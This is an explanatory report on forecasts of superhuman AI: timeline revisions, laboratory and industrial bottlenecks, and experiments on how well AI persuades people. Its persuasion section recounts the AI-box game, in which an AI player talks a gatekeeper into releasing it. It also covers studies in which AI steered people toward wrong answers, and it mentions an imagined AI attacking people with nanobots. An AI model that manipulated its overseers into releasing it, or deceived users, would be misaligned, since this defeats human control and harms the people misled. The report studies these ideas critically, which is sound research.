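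The AI 2027 forecasters have changed their minds repeatedly. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By December 2025 their group, the AI Futures Project, had a new model with much later dates. Isshiki, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, attributes the delay to the limits on electricity, data centres and chips that the new model included. The dates then moved earlier in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and barely changed in the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026).

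| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence by early 2028 (scenario) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that can automate all white-collar work |

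An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is one it would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. The table's rows cover different milestones and forecasters, so they don't form a single series. Still, dates that move by years within eleven months should have wide error bars.

The November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), came five days after METR's report on Anthropic, the evidence that influenced it most. They used METR's estimates to calculate that AI was making progress at 1.7 times the historical rate, a pace it reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Three months before the revision, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that pace by November.

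The size of this surprise depends on the overall speed-up, v, which is uncertain. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, its contribution is 1 + 0.8 × (v − 1). METR's range for v, 1.3 to 3, puts that contribution between 1.2 and 2.6, and the low end would hardly have been surprising. Naam also reports that Garicano and Imas can explain much of the acceleration by higher spending and other inputs.

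In one of the revision's methods, Lifland and colleagues assumed no further acceleration. They extended the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line and still projected a superhuman AI researcher by about the end of 2027. If they are right, ordinary progress could soon make full automation of research possible, and perhaps an intelligence explosion too. The extrapolation assumes that judgement will improve as predictably as coding has, but METR's tests of open-ended tasks give some reason to doubt this.

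Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but less far. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in AI safety still think extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Many of them revised their forecasts after reading the same redacted report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

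### Whether the difference matters

Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that if steady progress leads this far, debating explosions may be a distraction. If AI progress explodes beyond some threshold, he argues, AI will reach that threshold unless people stop development completely, which he thinks they could not do. Halving the pace would only delay an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. If there is no such threshold, he expects steady progress to produce superhuman AI anyway.

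Smith adds that AI's effects could be abrupt even if its abilities improve smoothly. Electrification and computerised machines did little for a business until they were worth adopting, then raised its productivity quickly, and then the gains shrank. AI could transform one industry after another in the same way while its ECI score rose in a straight line.

He is right that people should prepare for very powerful AI in either case, and they could lose control of it without any sudden leap. But an intelligence explosion would give them less warning. On the steady trend, AI would take about 16 months to go from tasks that occupy a person for a month (160 hours) to tasks that take a year (2,000 hours). If five years of progress fitted into one, it would take about three months. A regulator that needs a year to test a new ability and write a rule about it would be in time only on the steady trend.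 Secrecy would also matter more at the faster pace, because a company that releases each model six months after finishing it would keep the public 35 ECI points behind instead of seven.

Smith accepts that slowing AI down might give safety research time to catch up if progress is steady, and thinks it fails only in an explosion. Anyone deciding whether a slowdown is worthwhile therefore needs to estimate how likely an explosion is. Since nobody can estimate this precisely, Mowshowitz recommends plans that would work if the crucial events came in 2027 and would not fail if they came later.

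## Assessing delays from laboratories, factories and clinical trials

A computer in a data centre could check Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but someone has to make a new medicine, material or power station and test it. Many people who do that work therefore expect superhuman thinking to speed it up much less than mathematics. Mukunda, for example, argues in The Korea Times that a better mind might raise the hit rate in cancer research but can't avoid experiments on living systems that take years to respond.

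### What thinking cannot supply

Some facts aren't in any existing record. For example, somebody usually has to make and test a new material to learn how strong it is. Dasey also points out that thousands of failed experiments stay in laboratory notebooks, so a model trained on every published paper would have far more information about what worked than about what didn't. Amodei, who used to measure proteins, thinks unclear data is a bigger problem in biology than too little data. A huge survey of the proteins in a sample may not record which type of cell each one came from, and rereading the survey can't recover that information.

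Simulation can replace some experiments, but the computing it needs can grow very fast with the size of the system. In quantum mechanics, an exact description of n particles that can each be in two states takes 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations. With the most popular one, density functional theory, the computing needed typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a system ten times larger takes about 1,000 times as much. With a more accurate standard method, it grows with the seventh power, so the larger system takes ten million times as much.

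In chaotic systems, such as the weather or three bodies orbiting one another, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow quickly and limit how far ahead anyone can forecast. Suppose a forecast starts with an error a thousandth of the size that would make it useless, and the error doubles every two days. The forecast lasts about 20 days. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends it to only about 40 days. Better reasoning helps even less if the equations are already right.

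These limits apply to calculating an answer from first principles. A model can sometimes avoid them by learning from data. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins far better than decades of physics modelling had, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. The limits on simulation are therefore most serious for things nobody has measured yet, where a substitute for experiments would also be most valuable.

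Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months and human trials years. Manufacturers wait for parts and building permits. Regulators may also face questions that existing rules don't answer. If an AI designed a different mixture of drugs for each patient, Dasey asks, would regulators be approving the mixture, the method or the AI?

### Delay and output in drug development

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six years to test in people, and one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches patients. AI could change any of these numbers.

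| Change | Time from start to approval | Approved drugs per 100 that enter trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 10 |
| Discovery 100 times faster | about 6 years | 10 |
| Success rate rises to 30% | 10 years | 30 |
| Both | about 6 years | 30 |
| Both, and trials twice as fast | about 3 years | 30 |

Making drug discovery 100 times faster saves barely four years because, as Amdahl's law implies, the other stages still take as long as before. Raising the success rate of trials from 10% to 30% doesn't make the first drug arrive any sooner, but hospitals that can test 100 new drugs a year would eventually deliver 30 a year instead of ten. Faster discovery also raises output if trials have been short of good candidates. Sceptics can therefore be right about the delay even if optimists are right about the same laboratory's output.

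So far, the evidence that AI speeds up drug discovery is stronger than the evidence that it makes drugs more likely to succeed. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the target for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease, and to design the molecule. DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* reports that early discovery took 18 months and 78 molecules, while getting a conventional drug ready for human tests usually takes four to five years. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20.

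The next stage is slower. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in the final, Phase III trial. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) reports that the trial will treat 320 patients at 47 sites for 52 weeks and should run until the end of 2029. The trial would therefore last about 40 months, although each patient is treated for only 12. Much of the remaining time goes on tasks such as recruiting patients and analysing results, so better organisation could shorten the trial considerably even if patients' lungs respond to the drug no faster.

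The success rate is harder to improve, because most drugs fail late. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the US regulator's rough figures for each phase. Phase I mainly tests safety, and 70 per cent of drugs pass it. Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and 33 per cent of the drugs that reach it pass. Of those, 25 to 30 per cent pass Phase III, so only 6 or 7 per cent of the drugs that enter Phase I pass all three.

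City News Service cites a 2024 analysis in which AI-discovered drugs passed Phase I 80 to 90 per cent of the time and Phase II about 40 per cent, no better than conventional drugs in Phase II, though the sample was small. Raising Phase I success alone from 70 to 85 per cent increases the number of successful drugs by only a fifth. To triple that number, AI would also have to raise Phase II success to about 52 per cent and Phase III success to about 43 per cent. Success in those phases depends on how a disease behaves in varied human bodies. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel prize for computer models of chemistry, says there are good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients.

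No drug discovered by AI had full US approval by October 2026, and some have failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes one failure, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. AIAIAI.FYI lists zasocitinib as the closest to approval, with a decision due in early 2027. Even its approval would be disputed as evidence of AI drug discovery, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

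Much better drugs would also be quicker to test. The usual formula for the number of patients in each half of a trial is roughly:

patients per group = 16/d²

Here d is the drug's average benefit divided by the natural spread between patients. If d is 0.2, each group needs about 400 people, and if d is 0.8, it needs 25. Amodei similarly blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, and notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. Those trials were quick partly because many unvaccinated people soon caught the disease. A drug against ageing might take decades to show even a large effect, unless researchers found an earlier sign that reliably predicted it.

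### Proteins from a general-purpose model

Protein design comes at the start of this process, and AI now does it well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets, several of them involved in cancer or immune disease. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated the proteins' three-dimensional shapes. A specialised model then proposed the sequence of chemical building blocks for each shape, and other models helped choose which candidates to make. The figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026).

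| Task | Tested | Attached to target |
|---|---|---|
| New proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New sequences for three new shapes | 107 | 14 (13%) |
| New sequences for known proteins that bind PD-1 | 59 | 8 (14%) |
| The same for VEGF-A | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| The same for MDM2 | 88 | 75 (85%) |
| Redesigned small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |

Even an 11 per cent success rate is useful, because a laboratory can test many proteins at once. If each design has an 11 per cent chance of working, a batch of 40 has a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one that works. At 1 per cent, the batch's chance would be only a third. But the rate varied widely between targets. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes, and another for just one.

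Some scientists suspect that language models are partly reproducing proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI's best evidence against this is two sequences that the model proposed for the same new shape, which differed at 44 positions and both showed signs of binding. The company acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported higher success rates, though the two teams may have filtered designs or defined binding differently.

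The experiment shows that AI can get useful results from a single batch of laboratory work, which badly weakens the claim that intelligence can contribute little in biology. But it still needed the laboratory, and OpenAI had itself warned in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value. Years of trials are also still needed to test whether a protein that binds to its target reaches the right tissue, does something useful there and is safe.

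### Molecular nanotechnology

The most extreme forecasts rely on machines much stranger than proteins. *Grey goo is unlikely* quotes a scenario in which Yudkowsky imagines an AI making "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and attack on a timer. He offers this as a minimum for what a superintelligence could do. If a superintelligence could build these machines in days, starting with a few mail-order proteins, the delays of ordinary industry would hardly matter.

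The idea draws on the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build objects molecule by molecule with miniature factory machinery. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which later pursued it, describes a desktop machine that would turn simple gases such as propane into large diamond-like products with each atom in its intended place.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist and Drexler's best-known critic, argued in a published exchange in 2003 that pushing two molecules together is not enough to make them react as intended, because many surrounding atoms have to be guided too. He said this would take "something very much like an enzyme", and the enzymes we know work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler replied that his machines would hold reactive molecules in position mechanically and would need neither enzymes nor water. Living cells already build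 proteins to a stored plan, so programmable assembly is possible, but the exchange did not settle whether anyone could do it with diamond.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, looked at what happened when people tried. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* goes through one of the Nanofactory Collaboration's basic steps, which was to use a tiny tool to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. At that scale the tool can't simply let go. It has to bond to the atoms and then break the bond. Quantum calculations showed that the atoms would readily attach to the surface, but when the tool pulled away, keeping them took less energy than leaving them behind. In simulations, the better of two designs failed four times out of five. The tools would also stick to each other. A later and more detailed simulation found that the better design worked every time,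 which titotal doubts.

No experiment settled the matter. Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham, the only one in the project doing experiments, gave up on diamond after ten months. Only one group had ever imaged the relevant diamond surface, so the team could not have told whether a placement had worked. It moved to silicon and built a mechanical switch. The project never placed those first two atoms, though it had hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

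titotal guesses that such machines are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. That guess doesn't cover a superintelligence, as one reader complained, and titotal's look at faster research assumes no intelligence explosion. The history is more useful than the date. Years of competent theory hadn't revealed that imaging would stop the work, and an AI planning the same project from the literature could have been caught out in the same way. It might find another route, but it would need experiments to discover whether that route worked.

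Other readers objected that an AI trying to cause destruction could use engineered bacteria instead of diamond. That is a fair point about the danger, but it relies on a different mechanism, and another reader argued that people should become somewhat less confident in a conclusion when an example often used to support it fails. OpenAI's proteins make the first stage of Yudkowsky's story, custom proteins on demand, more believable than when he wrote it, though they are still far from a machine that builds other machines.

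### Factories, chips and power

Mukunda's main historical example is the Manhattan Project, which gathered some of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos to design an atomic bomb. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the project's cost up to the end of 1945.

| Part of the project | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | $1,188m | 63% |
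| Hanford (plutonium) | $390m | 21% |
| Raw and special materials | $103m | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74m | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70m | 4% |
| Overheads and heavy-water plants | $64m | 3% |

About 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants to make the explosive material. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein adds that German scientists understood nearly as much but never came close to an industrial programme.

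The comparison is good evidence that a design is useless without the means to build it. It is weaker evidence about how much intelligence mattered, since a 4 per cent share of the cost doesn't measure importance, and the plants also took a great deal of engineering thought. Oak Ridge used three methods of enriching uranium, partly because nobody knew in advance which would work well enough. A better-informed planner might have built fewer plants. The whole system took only about three years to build, because a government at war gave it money, workers and priority. The need to build industrial plants can therefore delay an invention by years, but not necessarily by decades.

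The Korea Times puts capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at roughly $760 billion in 2026, well over ten times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. If all of it went on AI data centres at an assumed $40 billion per gigawatt, chips included, it would pay for 19 gigawatts of capacity, which would need about the output of 19 large nuclear reactors. The data centres would be usable only once the chips, memory and electricity had all arrived.

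Suppose suppliers can provide enough processors for 100 data centres, enough memory for 80 and enough power for 60. Only 60 can run, and an AI that doubled the output of processors would not increase that number. If an AI instead halved the power each data centre needs, there would be enough power for 120, but only 80 could run because memory would become the limit. These shortages matter less to an intelligence explosion driven purely by better software, which would run on chips that companies already have.

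### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei accepts most of these limits and still expects extraordinary progress. He applies the economists' idea of marginal returns to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. In biology, he thinks millions of copies of an AI better than Nobel prize-winners could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

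Amodei's forecast rests on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of progress in biology. Many of these discoveries don't depend on each other, so copies of an AI could pursue them at the same time. He also expects AI to run the whole research process, directing robots or technicians, and not just analyse other people's data.

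He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because some experiments have to follow others:

shortest time = number of successive rounds × time per round

Thirty rounds of experiments, at four months each, take ten years. If better choices of experiment cut the number of rounds to ten and robots cut each round to two months, the work takes 20 months. With only one of these changes, it would still take more than three years. Automated chemistry already shows that machines can shorten some rounds, but titotal points out that building a laboratory able to automate every kind of experiment would itself be a massive project. An AI would have to get it built using the slow laboratories that exist now.

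The weakest part of Amodei's forecast is the last step, from discovery to treatment. He assumes that a drug could take about a year from start to finish, while rentosertib's final trial alone will take more than three. Running more trials side by side doesn't solve this if researchers need the results of one drug to design the next. In ten years, six-year trials allow one generation of drugs to finish and a second to start, while one-year trials would allow perhaps eight or nine generations. His compressed century is plausible for laboratory biology if AI becomes as capable as he supposes. For medicine, it also requires much faster trials, which depend partly on stronger drugs and partly on regulators.

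### How quickly institutions adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor think the most important delays come after a new AI method is invented. They divide the path from invention to effects on society into four stages: inventing the method, turning it into products, early use, and slower changes to organisations and laws to accommodate it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many limits lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Its example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm caused by not modernising it.

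Many people can also adopt a technology but use it little. Narayanan reports in *AI Normal Technology* that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in the early years of chatbots, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. The speed of adoption also varies by field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that coding assistants spread among programmers within one to four years, whereas medical AI that matches experts in studies often needs another three to five years before wide use.

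The opposing view is that AI could help with its own adoption by learning each organisation's habits and fixing whatever stops people using it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out both positions and concludes that current data fit either, because the productivity gains from a new technology can take years to appear. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that a gradual start doesn't prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

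Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for hospitals, courts and other public bodies. It applies less to a company that uses AI in its own laboratories, since the company needs few others to change. Amodei notes that medicine also has an unusual advantage, because doctors generally use a drug once it is approved.

### Indicators to follow

| Indicator | Position in late 2026 | Sign that the delay is shrinking |
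|---|---|---|
| Phase II success of AI-discovered drugs | About 40%, no clear advantage | Above 50% across several dozen drugs |
| Length of Phase III trials | Over three years for rentosertib | Similar trials that finish in half the time |
| Share of new protein designs that bind | 11%, with help from specialised models | Reliable success on hard targets in one batch |
| Atom-by-atom building with diamond | No placement by the Nanofactory Collaboration | Several laboratories repeat a placement and image it |
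| Time from ordering a data centre to running it | Depends on chips, memory and power together | Shorter times even as orders grow |
| Delay before hospitals adopt proven AI | Often three to five years | One or two years, without more harm to patients |

Phase II results are probably the most informative of these, because they arrive sooner than Phase III results and test AI's predictions about disease, not only about molecules. At the usual success rate of 33 per cent, about ten of 30 drugs would pass. If 18 passed, this would be unlikely to be luck, but the companies might have picked easier diseases. A fair comparison would therefore match each AI-discovered drug with conventional drugs for the same disease.

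## Measuring how well AI persuades and manipulates people

An AI that can't make cells divide faster might still shorten a clinical trial by persuading regulators to accept a smaller one. Some people expect that a superhuman AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything, in which case human institutions would hardly slow it down. Sceptics reply that people resist changing their beliefs, have little attention to spare, drift back to their old opinions and also hear opposing arguments.

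### The AI-box games and the case against gullibility

Yudkowsky's AI box game is an early illustration of the strong claim. One player acts as an AI locked in a computer, and the other acts as a gatekeeper who can release it. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* summarises the rules. The two talk by text for two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to the release. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats. In the first two games, Yudkowsky played the AI and promised his opponents $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in.

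An online history, *AI-Box Experiment*, counts three wins for the AI player in five games. Many readers couldn't see how the AI player could ever win. One, whom Yudkowsky quotes in *Shut up and do the impossible*, pointed out that a gatekeeper could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages.

The games are weak evidence. The rules keep the conversations secret, so nobody can check what worked or how seriously the gatekeepers took a $10 stake. Three wins in five games are consistent with a true success rate between about 15 and 95 per cent. At most, the games show that some people lose a contest that onlookers think is impossible to lose. Defenders argue that a real gatekeeper would face a far cleverer opponent for years instead of two hours.

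Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, makes the sceptical case in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He told 80,000 Hours that mass persuasion is very hard for preachers, politicians and advertisers alike. According to the publisher's summary, De Gruyter Brill's *Not Born Yesterday*, he attributes this to "open vigilance", meaning that people weigh many cues about a message and its source. This protects them from harmful beliefs but lets them change their minds when the evidence is good. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are less gullible than commonly thought, but doubts Mercier's further claim that deception is therefore rare and seldom works. Mercier's expertise is in human persuaders, and his book predates modern chatbots.

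### What the experiments measure

Persuasion is communication that shapes, reinforces or changes what people believe, feel or do. Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something false. Manipulation exploits a weakness in someone's reasoning or situation, for instance with false urgency or guilt, and it can use true statements.

Most experiments measure only persuasion, by asking people how much they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. Quizzes with known answers can also measure deception. Manipulation is harder to measure, because a model can use manipulative tactics that fail, or change minds with honest arguments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine studies with 10,101 people, therefore records a model's use of manipulative cues separately from any change in belief or behaviour.

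Interest in AI persuasion grew in 2024, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking to GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, from faked moon landings to vaccine plots, and that the effect lasted at least two months. This counts against the idea that such believers ignore evidence and fits Mercier's view that good evidence can change minds. Costello and colleagues have since found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

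### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested which features of a chatbot make it persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

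| Change to the chatbot | Extra persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 | Higher, if later training stays the same |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 | 13 points fewer accurate claims |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 | 2 points fewer |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 16 points fewer for the newer GPT-4o |
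| Personal information about the user | 0.4 | – |

Personal information had only a small effect on persuasion, which counts against the popular fear that AI will find the one argument each person is vulnerable to. Making many checkable claims increased persuasion most. Models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong, but the errors were probably a by-product, because telling one model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

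The result for compute matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase, going from a 12-point shift to a 50-point one would take about 24 tenfold increases. Extrapolating a straight line that far is unreliable, and better training methods added more than size did, but nothing in these results suggests that persuasion rises as steeply as mathematical ability has. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of everything they tried would shift opinion by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed.

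### AI against human persuaders

Earlier studies comparing how persuasive AI and people are gave conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. Results may also have differed because the human persuaders in many studies had little incentive to try.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), which other researchers often cite under Philipp Schoenegger's name, reports an experiment that recruited 1,242 people. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each, while a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards the right or wrong answer, chosen at random. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and the human persuaders were also paid.

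| Persuader's aim | Quiz takers who followed Claude | Quiz takers who followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 89% | 85% |
| Wrong answer | 46% | 35% |

These figures include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, so they overstate how many people changed their minds. People resisted bad advice far more than good advice, as the gap between the rows shows, which supports Mercier. The difference between the columns is worrying because Claude's biggest advantage was in misleading people, but that advantage faded during the quiz as people learned that their partner was unreliable.

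The quiz is also relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Following bad advice cost quiz takers money, and Claude was better than the human persuaders at getting them to follow it. But those persuaders were motivated amateurs and the sums were small, so the result doesn't yet refute the prediction.

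AI has since beaten trained persuaders in a different kind of contest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The human persuaders included world champion debaters who had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The table shows the average shift in people's views on British policy issues, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

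| Human persuaders | Their average shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching on the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as AI's average. On this evidence, AI is already superhuman at short political arguments in text, without an intelligence explosion. But it is still far from able to persuade everyone of any position. Of the people who started out opposed, 48 per cent ended up on the AI's side, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

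AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to a debater's pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This result makes exceptional psychological insight a less likely explanation for the advantage. It also suggests that AI might do no better than a good human persuader in a spoken conversation, where it can't talk much faster than a person.

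One finding counts against Mercier. People could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had lied, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Vigilance may work well when people know the subject or get feedback, as in the quiz, but badly when they face 37 unfamiliar claims in 15 minutes.

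### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The 2026 study followed up with 2,782 people after five to ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The sceptics are therefore right that most of the change fades, but a little of it lasts longer than a constant rate of decay would predict. If 60 per cent of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only about 1 per cent would be left after five months, but about 14 per cent of AI's effect remained. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the fading happens early.

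### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters less if people don't act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, using real petitions and donations in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. A conversation with an AI of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

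Across 15 versions of the chatbot, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on petition signatures (a correlation of 0.05). Arguing with facts, the best way to change opinions, was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still added 16 points. A mixture of all the strategies, including helping people plan when and how to act, added 24. The chatbots mostly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with the petition, but got signatures from people who already agreed. Experiments that measure only opinions can therefore miss AI's power to mobilise supporters.

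AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the last of the 2026 team's four experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

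### Why reach matters more than skill

The effect of a campaign on public opinion is a product of four factors:

total change = people reached × share who engage × change in view × share that lasts

Suppose a campaign offers a conversation to 10 million people and 1 per cent take part. Each participant shifts by 13 points, and 15 per cent of the shift lasts. The lasting shift totals 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 13 × 0.15 = 195,000 points, equivalent to 1,950 people moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement.

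| Assumption changed | Equivalent number of complete conversions |
|---|---|
| None | 1,950 |
| AI is twice as persuasive | 3,900 |
| The whole effect lasts | 13,000 |
| Half of the people engage | 97,500 |
| The campaign reaches 1.2 billion people | 234,000 |

Doubling any factor doubles the total, but some factors can change far more than others. The lasting share can rise at most about sevenfold. The share of people who engage could be anything from almost none to nearly all, and the 1 per cent here is only a guess. The sceptics' best argument is that researchers paid people to talk in the experiments. All three Hackenburg teams accept that such engagement may be hard to get outside a paid study.

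The argument has weakened, because people now seek out chatbots. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A political campaign still has to compete for their attention, but the company that runs the chatbot already has it, and a misaligned model would too. If one user in ten discussed a contested subject with a chatbot that argued for one side, the same arithmetic would give 2.3 million complete conversions. This is probably too high, because most of those conversations would be less intense than those in the experiments. Users and journalists might also notice the bias, though a slight one would be harder to spot.

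If two rival parties reach the same voters with equally good AI, their efforts largely cancel out. But this safeguard fails if both parties depend on the same supplier and it decides which positions its model will argue for. The 2026 team also raises this danger.

### Influence campaigns in the field

Evidence from real campaigns also suggests that reach matters most. In 2024 Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said in a report carried by LAist that AI helped covert campaigns produce material but not reach an audience. OpenAI rates these campaigns on the six-step Breakout Scale, where 1 means the material stayed on a single platform. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, none of the campaigns it described that year rated above 2.

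Two years later the ratings varied much more. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* gives both campaigns' ratings. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* gives the rating of a Chinese-linked campaign from June.

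| Activity | Main route to the public | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked posts about data centres | Suspected fake accounts on X | 1 |
| Iranian comments on politics | Social media | 2 |
| Iranian articles on the conflict with the US | About a dozen real news and opinion sites | 4 |
| Russian campaign in Latin America | A front research centre, forgeries and tricked institutions | 5 |

The two Iranian rows come close to a controlled comparison. The same operators used the same AI, but their comments attracted few likes or replies, while they placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. One of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. AI did help with the writing. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University,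 told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian campaign would have struggled to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish.

The Russian campaign relied more on old methods. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes how operatives posed as a Peruvian education authority and got schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news outlet reported one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The operatives used AI mainly to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate front organisation that still attracted few people.

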